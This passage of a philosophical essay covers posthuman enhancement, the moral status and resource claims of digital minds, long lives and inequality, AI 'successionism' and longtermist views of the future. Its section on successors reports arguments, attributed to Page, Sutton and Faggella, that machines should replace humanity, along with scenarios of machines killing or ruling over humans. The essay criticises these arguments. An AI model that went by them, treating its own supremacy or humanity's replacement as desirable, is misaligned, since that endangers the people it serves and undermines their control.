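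The wedding speech comes closest to combining a chosen purpose with a real need. If a friend cares whether you wrote it yourself and you didn't, no machine can make up for that. Bostrom suggests that people could give one another such purposes. In the simplest version, one person arranges to be happier if another does a particular thing. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky", and it would be if the first person had no other reason to want it. It is less gimmicky when the wish already exists, as when a grandmother hopes that her descendants will remember her. Most families and religions already depend on such wishes, so people wouldn't have to invent them.

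Alexander doubts that sport and religion would survive complete knowledge. He asks whether weightlifting would still be a sport if a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would lift in two years. It might not be worth watching. Yet most marathon runners know they won't win and can guess their times fairly well, and they run anyway. Religion could be harder to preserve. If superintelligence proved that there was no God, believers would lose the reason for their rituals, and if it proved one faith correct, worship might feel like a bureaucratic chore.

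Bostrom briefly mentions places where utopia is suspended for people who want real danger, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse would get no help. Alexander likes this idea best, but he sees a problem if the dying climber shouts that he has changed his mind. Rescuing him would remove the risk he came for, while refusing would mean letting a man die for a game. Alexander also imagines people who erase their memories and live as Napoleon for a century. Their needs would feel entirely real to them, so the chosen limit would be hard to tell from a natural one. However, children born in such a place would not have chosen that limit.

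A different reply is that life can have meaning even if nobody needs you. According to the philosopher Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom accepts that utopian lives would fall short on Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, which requires people to produce something of value. But Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good wouldn't be enough. Hammerton finds this account plausible, but objects that Bostrom neither defends it against its rivals nor explains how to weigh lost meaning against added pleasure. Robin Hanson's post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a reviewer who complains more bluntly that, after a long build-up, Bostrom runs out of time and leaves his central question unanswered.

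Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* objects that the discussion assumes people will still have the desires they evolved on the African savanna. Living in a solved world would change people, so today's need for purpose may be the wrong test of life there. People who could alter their own desires could remove the wish to be needed, as they might remove a craving for cigarettes. But their contentment afterwards wouldn't show that they had lost nothing worth keeping, just as the violinist's contentment with counting blades of grass didn't show it.

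## Equality, power and moral status among humans and posthumans

Posthuman life could be very good for the people who live it and still be bad for everyone else. Francis Fukuyama worries mainly about its effect on political equality. Democracies give the same vote and basic rights to a brilliant surgeon and to someone who can't read. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that they can do so because all humans share an essential quality, which he called "Factor X". If technology altered that quality in some people, he feared, equal rights would lose their basis.

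### Factor X and the designed child

Fukuyama thinks Factor X lies in how reason, language, emotion and other traits combine in a whole human being, not in any one of them. That makes it hard to say which enhancements would damage it, since a woman who doubled her memory would still reason, talk and love. Newborn babies also pose a problem, because they can't reason or talk. If they have Factor X simply because they are human, then Factor X just means belonging to the species, and Fukuyama still has to explain why species matters more than what a being can think and feel.

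Bostrom replies that "dignity" can mean either moral status, especially the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence, which people have in very different degrees. He thinks posthumans could have dignity in both senses. He also denies that recognising new beings would leave less respect for everyone else. Western societies once gave full status only to some men, and later extended it to poor men, women and non-white people without taking it from those who already had it.

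That history is encouraging, but the newcomers in those cases had less power than the people who admitted them. Posthumans might have more power than we do. We would then depend on them to respect us, and the history of how powerful groups treat weaker ones is much less encouraging.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that someone whose parents had chosen her genes could not see herself as the sole author of her life. She couldn't give up her genes the way a teenager can give up the religion or piano lessons her parents chose for her. She also couldn't become her parents' equal as children usually do, because they would have shaped her in a way that she could never shape them. Habermas accepted genetic treatment for serious diseases, since parents can safely assume that the child would agree to it.

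Bostrom answers that a person whose genes came from chance didn't choose them either, and that better health and wider talents usually give people more choices. He recalls that predictions in the 1970s of severe psychological damage to children conceived through IVF proved false. He also argues that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it on the grounds that a child might one day feel her parents had programmed her.

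These replies work well for abilities that are useful in almost any life, but less well when parents choose genes with a particular career in mind. A girl designed to be a violinist would probably know what her parents expected of her, though ambitious parents already put that kind of pressure on children with tutors and training. Embryo selection creates another problem for Habermas. If the parents had chosen differently, they would have had a different child, so they haven't deprived the child they selected of any life she could have had.

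### Could anyone rank above a person?

Moral status is the degree to which others must respect a being's interests and rights for its own sake. Most people think a sheep has some moral status and a person has more. If posthumans had more than we do, Fukuyama's fear of unequal rights would be justified even if they gave us all the respect our status required.

Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that nobody has given a convincing account of what a moral status higher than that of persons would be. He treats being a person as a threshold. On the account he discusses most, a person is a being who can act for reasons and hold others accountable. Anyone who can do this has full moral status, and doing it better does not raise that status, which is why clever people have no more rights than others. A posthuman who reasoned far better than we do would be an enhanced person with the same moral status as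 us.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan doubts that human moral status is the highest possible. Many people describe persons as inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the greater good. McMahan argues that this protection has degrees, although it sounds absolute. Most of us think it could be right to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough disaster. If it would be right to kill one person to save 10,000, a being of higher status might be one whom it would be wrong to kill to save 10,000 people but right to kill to save a million.

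The philosopher Thomas Douglas distinguishes two kinds of threshold. Above a *strong* threshold, no improvement in mental capacity raises moral status. Above a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) compares a weak threshold to a language school with three classes. Students in the intermediate class may differ widely in how well they speak Spanish, but one who improves enough will move up. Equal moral status among all present humans is consistent with either kind of threshold, because the differences between us may be too small to matter.

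Agar counts three levels of moral status up to ours: rocks, which have none, then animals that can feel, then persons. He thinks the vast range of possible minds above ours probably contains at least one more. He isn't troubled by our failure to describe such a level, because a being that falls short of a mental standard usually can't understand that standard. He suggests that we defer on this question to sincere beings who are much cleverer than we are.

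Three levels of moral status are very little evidence for a fourth, especially when the lowest is that of rocks, which have none. Each step up also added a new capacity, first feeling and then accountability, whereas better reasoning extends a capacity we already have. Deferring to cleverer beings on this question would also be risky, because they would benefit from deciding that they mattered more. Human rulers have often sincerely believed that they mattered more than their subjects, and the same bias may partly explain why we rank sheep so low.

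Agar's main conclusion is that people should not create "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours. Scientists perform lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for humans, but they are not permitted to do this to one person for the benefit of others. Agar infers that if post-persons existed, it might be right for them to use us as we use monkeys. Since nobody has a duty to create beings with such strong claims, he thinks we should avoid doing so.

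Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, points out that monkeys fare badly partly because people mistreat them. Agar assumes that post-persons would always act rightly, and right action might include generous compensation for any harm. Douglas adds that even uncompensated harm might be outweighed. He imagines adding persons to a world that contains animals but no persons. This would make the animals' lives worse, but it would not obviously be wrong.

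His point about mistreatment is strong. Agar's argument also assumes that lethal experiments on monkeys are permissible, and anyone who rejects that has no reason to think post-persons could rightly experiment on us. The imagined world is less reassuring, because in the real case we would be in the animals' position. On a person-affecting view, no gain would count against our loss unless some of us became post-persons ourselves.

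### Minds that gain more from the same resources

A being could have a stronger claim to resources than we do because it would benefit more from them, even if its moral status were no higher than ours. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians seem obliged to give it everything.

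Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could become super-beneficiaries by being cheap to run, thinking thousands of times faster than we do, or feeling pleasures more intense than any of ours. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them as much. Engineers could design digital minds without that imbalance.

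In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If that amount is one unit, a year of human life takes 12 units and a year of digital life takes 0.1. Suppose ten humans and ten digital minds share 240 units, a year of life is equally good for everyone, and a digital mind can use extra energy to run faster and experience more years. The table shows what each would get, and what would happen if the digital minds copied themselves until there were 990.

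| Rule | Each human, with 10 digital minds | Each digital mind, with 10 | Each human, with 990 | Each digital mind, with 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total of life-years | Nothing | 240 years | Nothing | 2.4 years |
| Equal shares of energy | 1 year | 120 years | 7 days | 2.4 years |
| A year for everyone, then equal shares of the rest | 18 months | 60 years | 1 year | 1.2 years |

A utilitarian would give all the energy to the digital minds, because it would support 2,400 years of digital life but only 20 years of human life. Equal shares keep the humans alive at first, but once the digital minds have multiplied, each share is too small to sustain a human. Guaranteeing everyone enough energy for a year of life works until there are 1,200 digital minds, when the guarantee uses up all the energy. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about a universal basic income, which rapid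 copying could soon make unaffordable.

Another criticism of *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, made in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, is that it conflates two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. One digital mind might benefit more than one human, or a billion ordinary digital minds might outweigh humans by number alone. The distinction matters because a society could limit the number of digital minds by restricting copying, without deciding that anyone counts for less. But if each digital mind gained 120 times as much as a human from the same energy, restricting copying would not remove the conflict.

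Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and humans could still do very well. If the economy grew to 10,000 times its present size, 0.01% of it would equal everything the world produces today.

The agreement would be harder to keep than to make, because the digital minds could vastly outnumber us and would then control any democracy that gave each of them a vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing most of them to want to protect human interests. They recognise that this resembles designing a child's preferences, but argue that programmers must choose some preferences because there is no natural default. That is a reasonable defence of choosing preferences, but it doesn't make the agreement fair, because beings designed to approve of an arrangement would approve of it even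 if it treated them badly.

### Agar's warning and Hughes's reply

Beings with greater power might ignore fair rules. The bioethicist George Annas and two colleagues warned that posthumans might see ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that humans might attack first out of fear. They wanted the law to treat inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argued that radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from ours. Even if they were kind, we would be ruled by people we couldn't understand.

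Posthumans could rule over humans without violence. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes how adults exclude children from voting and run institutions that some people with cognitive disabilities can't follow. Much cleverer beings might claim a similar right to set up a political system too complicated for us to take part in.

Bostrom thinks a war between two species is unlikely, because enhanced people would probably differ by degrees and overlap with unenhanced people. He also points out that the tallest 90% of people could already band together and enslave the shortest 10%, but don't. However, tall people don't think of themselves as a group, and people have often enslaved others over differences unrelated to ability. The risk would depend largely on whether enhanced people came to share an identity.

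Agar criticised four transhumanists in the book, including the sociologist James Hughes. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) now accepts that Agar identified a real danger but thinks it comes from machine minds. He argues that enhanced people will appear one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate. A woman who has a brain implant for dementia and then gene therapy to slow her ageing is still someone's daughter, and she still votes and pays taxes. But Hughes expects superintelligent machines to arrive all at once, and he says that even the companies building them don't understand them. He wants a "conservative immigration policy for machines", under which they would gain legal rights only as they earned trust.

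His argument is convincing for the woman he describes, but gradual change can still produce a very large gap. If enhancement raised one group's abilities by 1% a year, those abilities would be more than seven times as great after 200 years, though no new species would have appeared in any particular year. Some changes might not be gradual, since iterated embryo selection could produce children far beyond the human range in a single generation.

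Hughes would admit new kinds of mind to the moral community only if they were ready to live with us in "rough equality" and under moral codes both sides could understand. A posthuman whose thoughts no human could follow might fail that test as badly as a machine. His own standard therefore supports Agar's worry about radical enhancement, but not about moderate enhancement.

Hughes also says the most dangerous posthumans today are billionaires, because wealth gives them superhuman powers of surveillance and political influence. His example is Elon Musk, who paid $44 billion for Twitter. Calling billionaires posthuman uses the word loosely, but Hughes is right that power depends on much more than mental ability. In 2007 the economist Jay Zagorsky found that Americans with higher IQs had higher incomes but, after allowing for other factors, no detectable advantage in wealth. That may not hold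 for minds far beyond ours, but it suggests that moderately enhanced people would be more dangerous if they also owned most of the property.

### What long lives do to a society

Long lives could concentrate power even if nobody became cleverer. They would also affect how many people there were. When births and deaths balance,

population = births per year × life expectancy

About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 73 would eventually give a population of 9.5 billion, and a life expectancy of 1,400 would give about 180 billion. If everyone stopped ageing now and births stayed the same, there would still be only about 20 billion people after a century and 97 billion after a thousand years.

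Births might well fall, however. In 2010 Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova calculated that if nobody aged after 60 in Sweden, where women were having fewer than two children on average, the population would grow only from 9.1 million to 11.0 million in a hundred years.

If people lived 1,400 years, keeping the world's population at 9.5 billion would require births to fall to 6.8 million a year, about a twentieth of today's number. People under 30 would make up 2% of the population, compared with about half now. On a court of nine judges appointed for life, a death would create a vacancy about once every 155 years.

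Wealth would build up too. A woman who invested $1 million at 2% above inflation and spent none of the returns would have about $380 million after 300 years. If the money instead passed to a new generation every 30 years, split equally between two children each time, each heir would have about $370,000 after the same 300 years.

Science offers some evidence about what happens when leading figures die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the scientists' fields with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. The increase was largest for the most cited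 work, with papers in the top 1% rising by about 38%. Most of the new authors came from outside the field and brought in newer ideas.

The scientists rarely blocked newcomers directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the committees that award grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous figure.

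If famous scientists never aged, some fields might therefore stay closed to outsiders for centuries. But the newcomers didn't publish more papers overall, because they wrote less in their old fields, so the deaths changed the direction of research more than its amount. The deaths of old scientists also had little effect. Perhaps their fields had already begun to move on, in which case retirement or a change of subject could help as much as a death. Azoulay and colleagues wrote in a working paper that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". The published version draws no policy conclusions, because leading scientists may also help new fields get started.

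### What societies could do

Wide access to enhancement would do the most to prevent a biological upper class. In *Beyond the human race and human racism*, Hughes expects the main political divide to be between people who want everyone to have access and people who side with the companies and governments denying it. In *Transhumanism and enhanced longevity risks a new age of inequality*, Al-Rodhan also wants governments to prepare before treatments for ageing arrive.

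Access would depend heavily on price. Treating everyone alive at $1,000 each a year would cost about $8 trillion annually, somewhat less than the world now spends on health. At $10,000 each, it would take most of the world's economic output. Prices can fall a long way, as they did for HIV drugs, which cost more than $10,000 per patient a year in 2000 and under $100 by the late 2010s. But millions of people died while those drugs were too expensive for them. If the first people to stop ageing bought up land and companies before others could afford treatment, lower prices later wouldn't undo their advantage. Wide access also wouldn't protect people who refused enhancement.

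Term limits would stop long-lived judges and presidents from staying in office indefinitely. They would help less in science, where most of the leading figures held no office that a term limit could end. Universities could instead reserve some money for newcomers, or require senior researchers to change fields every few decades.

If people rarely died, governments that wanted to break up old fortunes would have to tax wealth during its owners' lifetimes, because inheritance taxes would collect very little. If fortunes pass to heirs every 30 years, a 40% inheritance tax collects about 1.3% of private wealth a year on average. If they passed only once every 1,400 years, the same tax would collect less than 0.03%.

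Limits on births may be unnecessary for humans, because many countries already have too few births to replace their populations. They could also be cruel, as they were under China's one-child policy, when officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations. A milder rule might regulate when people have children instead of how many. If couples still had two children, but at about 300 instead of 30, there would be roughly a tenth as many births each year.

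The case for limits on reproduction is much stronger if one mind can make thousands of copies of itself in a day. Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough money to support it, or issuing a fixed number of permits. Someone who copied herself might also have to share her single vote with the copies. They argue that such rules need not discriminate against digital minds, since we would probably accept similar rules for humans if humans could produce a baby every few minutes.

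People who wanted to remain unenhanced could also live apart. About 400,000 Amish people in North America avoid much modern technology and live safely in countries that could easily overpower them. By contrast, the United States made hundreds of treaties with Native Americans and broke many of them. A separate community would be safe only as long as its stronger neighbours kept their promises, so allies among the enhanced would protect it better than a border alone. It would also have to decide whether to let children leave if they wanted treatment for ageing. Letting them go might slowly empty the community, but keeping them there would mean they died centuries earlier than they had to.

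## Whether posthuman successors fulfil or end humanity's future

If young people kept leaving the communities that refused enhancement, the last unaltered human might die in a world of thriving posthumans, even though no one had harmed her or her neighbours. Some philosophers would call that world humanity's greatest success, and others would say humanity had gone extinct. They disagree partly about whether humans could survive alongside far more capable beings, and partly about what "humanity" means and why it should continue.

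### What longtermists want to protect

Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat to intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to its potential, without mentioning *Homo sapiens*. Toby Ord writes about "humanity" in *The Precipice* (2020), but says the word should include any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. He thinks that flourishing fully would probably transform us into something beyond present humanity, and that staying as we are forever might squander most of our potential.

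A future in which people stay human can therefore count as a catastrophe. In 2013 Bostrom listed "permanent stagnation" as a kind of existential catastrophe in which humanity survives but never reaches *technological maturity*, roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Scott Alexander made a similar judgement in a recent open letter, writing that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave" (quoted in the philosopher Émile Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, 2026).

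Calling a million years of healthy, peaceful human life a catastrophe sounds odd, because nothing terrible need have happened to anyone in that world. The label makes sense only on an impersonal view, which holds that an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone.

### Four outcomes

*Homo sapiens* could die out without successors, for example in a pandemic. It could also change slowly into something else. Every child would belong to the same species as her parents, as children have for some 300,000 years, yet her distant descendants might not be human. Machines not modelled on the human brain could replace us, either by killing us or by outlasting us as births fell. Humans and posthumans could also coexist.

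| Outcome | Do humans remain? | Who inherits the future? | Is it a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death without successors | No | Nobody | Yes |
| Gradual change | No, but nobody has to die early | Our descendants | Not if their future is good |
| Replacement by unrelated machines | No | The machines | Depends on the value of what they do and feel |
| Coexistence | Yes | Humans and posthumans | Not if their shared future is good |

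Replacement by machines is the hardest case. If the machines count as intelligent life from Earth, that life has not gone extinct under the wording of the definition, even if the machines killed every human being. Whether the outcome is a catastrophe then depends on whether their future is desirable. Many people would find this a strange way to judge the killing of all humans, and a longtermist can agree that the killing would be a terrible wrong however the machines' descendants turned out.

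### The case for machine heirs

*AI successionists* believe that machines should inherit the world, even if humans die out as a result. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a 2015 party that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution". He called Elon Musk a speciesist for siding with humans.

The idea attracted much more attention in 2026. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York that drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, wants to create what he calls a "worthy successor". His definition, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces from a *Wired* article, is an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity,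 determine the future of life.

According to Vox, Faggella told an audience that consciousness may be rarer and more precious than anything else. He compared it to a flame, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He thinks that if machines could carry the flame much further and feel kinds of bliss we can't imagine, we should let them.

Richard Sutton, who won computer science's Turing Award in 2025, compares AIs to children. In an interview that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked about AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) had earlier quoted him as saying that the light of humanity could go on without "meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, replied that people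 like Larry Page and Sutton were playing dice with humanity's future and that this should be a crime.

The successionists have good grounds for saying that value doesn't depend on DNA, since it would be wrong to torture an alien that could think and suffer as we do. But it doesn't follow that humans should give way. One torch can light another without going out, so Faggella needs some further reason why humans couldn't remain. Sutton's comparison with children has the same gap, because most parents hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did without hoping to be killed by them.

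Another argument for replacement is that machines could surpass humans in ability. Shapiro (2026) makes this case in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, though he no longer believes its conclusion. He rightly points out that humans are physical machines, and that no law of science or engineering guarantees they will always be superior to other machines. But greater ability doesn't give anyone a right to another's place, because clever people would then have a right to replace everyone else.

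Replacing humans with machines might also end conscious experience, since nobody knows whether machines would be conscious. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander is more willing to accept AI successors if they are conscious, are clearly separate individuals, and care about things like art, science and philosophy. These conditions are sensible, but the first is both the most important and the hardest to check. If we are wrong about it, the universe could be full of activity that nobody experiences.

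### Musk's bootloader

A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called this terrifying and, like many others, thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

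In a later interview, on 1 December, which appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk predicted that machine intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. But he said humans should remain as a last line of safety, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. The future he likes best is that of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people and help them thrive.

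Yet in an October interview, which 虎嗅网 also translated, he said that humans could not keep final control and that superintelligence would treat us much as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Many people would hate this form of coexistence. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even the optimistic visions of AI leave little room for human self-determination. She describes a man building AI at a large laboratory who expected a benevolent machine to rule us permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

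Successionism probably has few supporters. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told a reporter that the belief is rare but that the people who share it hold very influential positions. If he is right, surveys of the public would be a poor measure of how much the idea matters.

### Does transhumanism also aim at extinction?

Torres, who from 2009 to 2019 belonged to the movement they now criticise, thinks the controversy over successionism hides a larger danger. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that most transhumanists in Silicon Valley also want posthumans to take over from our species, and disagree with successionists only about who the posthumans should be. Successionists would build new minds from scratch, while transhumanists want to become posthumans themselves by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds.

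Torres divides the project into two steps. People first create or become posthumans, and the posthumans then replace humanity. Torres calls accepting the first step but not the second the "coexistence view", and considers it wholly implausible. Torres argues that once posthumans ran everything, humans would be useless to them and would still consume land and energy they could use for other purposes, so Torres sees no reason why they would keep us for long.

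Some people's remarks support Torres. At the New York gathering, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans, and that only a select group would make it through. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interviewer asking the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, and Thiel hesitating for a long time before answering yes. Torres also argues that an uploaded copy would not be the person who paid for it. If so, universal uploading would replace humanity even if everyone had chosen it.

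But predicting that a plan will end in extinction doesn't show that its supporters want extinction. Many transhumanists sincerely hope that humans and posthumans will coexist. They may be naive, and if the danger is obvious, they can be blamed for recklessly ignoring it.

Torres's prediction also does not follow just from humans being useless to posthumans. People keep many things they have no use for, including old buildings, pandas and their great-grandparents' letters. Preserving humans could also take few of posthumans' resources. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that captured the rest could leave us the whole planet and lose almost no energy. However, posthumans would first face this choice while they still lived on Earth and needed the same land and power stations as we did. Humans have also driven many species to extinction that they had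 ample resources to save. Even if coexistence took few resources, someone would still have to want it and enforce it.

### Bacteria, birds and Neanderthals

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, defends transhumanism against two recent books. One of them, by the critic Adam Kirsch, groups transhumanists with radical environmentalists who would welcome a planet without people, because both imagine "a world without us". Ćirković answers that new forms of life don't have to extinguish old ones. Bacteria survived the evolution of more complex cells, and birds have prospered alongside mammals, often in the same places. He says most transhumanists don't regard the extinction of present humanity as necessary, unavoidable or desirable. He also argues that our values might survive the disappearance of our bodies.

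This refutes the idea that evolution *requires* replacement. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to us, because bacteria survived by living in many ways that larger organisms couldn't. Our own relatives are a closer comparison. About 100,000 years ago, several kinds of human were alive, including Neanderthals and Denisovans, and only *Homo sapiens* remains. Some Neanderthal DNA survives in living people, which is a kind of inheritance, though perhaps not an adequate one. The other great apes, our closest living relatives, are all endangered.

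Ćirković also quotes Robin Hanson, who says that AIs will be our descendants and that natural selection doesn't favour putting your own generation ahead of later ones. But people aren't obliged to do what natural selection favours, such as having as many children as possible. Calling AIs descendants also settles very little, because a nuclear missile descends from human work in the same sense as a firm's chatbot does.

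His best argument is that staying as we are may not be a stable choice. He asks whether a liberal society that took Kirsch's advice would have to ban advanced AI research, and what it would do about a fanatic with weapons of mass destruction. But slowing a change can be worthwhile even if nobody can prevent it forever.

### Why humans might matter to humans

Samuel answers the successionists that value is always value *to* someone, and "we're valuable to us". She thinks there is no cosmic vantage point from which a better species could outrank us. A successionist can reply that future machines would be valuable to themselves too, so her principle doesn't put humans first.

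Humans may care especially about their own kind, as parents care especially about their own children, but a parent may not harm other children to help her own. People who decline to create a successor aren't harming one, because it doesn't exist. Once successors exist and can suffer, the same partiality will justify much less. This is a reason to settle whether successors should be created before building any.

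Samuel rejects the ideas that certain fixed traits make us human and that technology should only cure diseases, because *Homo sapiens* has always been changing. Her position allows gradual change that people choose and understand, and it gives strong reason against replacing humanity. Like Cohen's conservatism, it explains why we humans should want humanity to continue, but it can't show that a universe with humans is better than one without them.

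### Why survival isn't enough

A civilisation of our descendants might last for billions of years and still waste nearly all of its opportunities. William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, one of longtermism's best-known defenders, therefore separates two tasks. *Surviving* means avoiding disasters that would destroy almost everything of value, and *Flourishing* means making the future better if we do survive. As a rough model,

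expected value = *S* × *F*

where:

- *S* is the chance of surviving this century;
- *F* is how good the future would be on average if we survived, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

MacAskill uses 80% for *S*, the chance of avoiding disaster, and 10% for *F*, the value of a surviving future relative to the best possible one. He says these figures are close to his own views. They give an expected value of 8%. Removing all risk of disaster would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. He admits that nobody knows how easy it is to improve the far future, so he claims only that the two tasks have roughly similar priority.

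"No Easy Eutopia", an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, helps explain his low figure for *F*. It argues that only a narrow range of possible futures comes close to the best, so even a world without poverty, war or disease could fall far short. A future's value may be the product of several factors, such as how many beings there are, how well each lives and whether society treats them all justly. If five factors each reach half their best level, the future achieves only 1/2⁵, or about 3%, of the possible value. The table compares multiplying five factors with averaging them.

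| How the five factors turn out | Value if they multiply | Value if we average them |
|---|---|---|
| All reach 90% | 59% | 90% |
| All reach 50% | 3% | 50% |
| Four are perfect and one reaches 10% | 10% | 82% |
| Four are perfect and one is zero | 0% | 80% |

In the last row, the missing factor could be consciousness. A vast, rich and orderly civilisation of machines that felt nothing would then be worth nothing, which seems right to anyone who thinks value requires experience. Other factors, such as justice, fit the model less well. If half the galaxy is unjust, people in the other half can still live well, so we should add the value of the two halves instead of multiplying them.

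The model also fails when two factors are negative, because their product is positive and two evils would count as a good. Multiplying does make sense with one negative factor. If the average life is worse than no life at all, more such lives make the future worse. A better model would multiply only where one factor sets the scale of another, and would add separate goods and harms.

The possibility of futures worse than extinction also weakens the case for survival. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 90% chance of reaching a tenth of the best feasible value and a 10% chance of becoming as bad as the best future would be good. Its expected value is 9% − 10%, or −1%, of the best feasible value, so preventing extinction would on average do slightly more harm than good. MacAskill expects terrible futures to be less common than missed opportunities, but he tentatively estimates that suffering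 should count 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. With those weights, a 1% to 2.4% chance of a future with as much suffering as the best would have happiness is enough to cancel the expected benefit of survival.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that the best futures are more likely than the worst because people sometimes do good for its own sake but hardly ever do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept this difference in motives but deny that it makes a good future likely, because it is much easier to harm than to benefit. Most drivers could kill a crowd on any day they chose, but could not save as many people. Terrible outcomes can therefore result from accidents or from side effects of what people do for themselves and their families.

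Factory farming supports their reply. Factory farms now raise more than 70 billion land animals a year, though hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer. Demand for cheap meat has been enough to keep the system going for decades. Posthumans who could create digital workers might treat them similarly, without malice.

### How the first choices could become permanent

Bad values have usually lasted only a limited time, partly because the people who held them died. Lock-in would remove that limit. Persson and Savulescu note that if values had been locked in during the eighteenth century, we would still have slavery.

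Three posthuman technologies would make lock-in easier. Rulers who didn't age could stay in power for centuries. Rulers could also design the minds of their successors, officials and citizens to share their aims, and alter themselves so that they never changed their minds. Competition might fix some values without anyone deciding to, but with these technologies a few people could fix values by choice.

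Invented numbers can illustrate how much ageing matters. If a new ruler takes over every 20 years and each has a 10% chance of rejecting the regime's central values, the chance that those values survive 50 successions, or 1,000 years, is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If rulers instead die only at the constant hazard of 0.0007 a year, the chance that the values last 1,000 years is about 93%. The model leaves out revolutions and changes of heart, which could end a regime sooner, but advanced surveillance and designed loyalty would make both less likely.

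Lock-in isn't always bad, since few people would regret a permanent end to torture. But whoever acts first would make their mistakes permanent along with their insights. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox": to prevent a more thorough lock-in, people have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as tolerance. Persson and Savulescu warn that a tolerant society gives intolerant groups room to grow, and that those groups might win.

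### A long reflection

Ord proposes that once humanity has made itself reasonably safe, it should think carefully about what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. This *long reflection* could last centuries. MacAskill treats it as one possible form of *viatopia*, his name for a state from which society can steer towards the best futures without yet knowing what they are. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views would thrive, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

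The proposal assumes that reflection would lead people to good conclusions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that they probably would not agree. Nearly everyone now wants health, wealth and freedom, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of them, someone who values only pleasure may want a life of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who values satisfying desires may consider almost worthless.

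The essay compares moral reflection to walking. If two people start together but their directions differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly three kilometres apart after 100 miles. Posthuman technology would widen the angle, because some people would stay human, others would enhance their bodies, and others would upload themselves and take on any of a million forms, each with different AI advisers.

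Superintelligent advisers could correct the false beliefs and faulty reasoning that probably cause much present disagreement. But people who start from different values and trust different ways of reflecting might still disagree, and some people might ignore their advisers' conclusions. MacAskill now estimates that the future, if we survive, will be 5% to 10% as valuable as the best future, up from his 2022 estimate of less than 1%.

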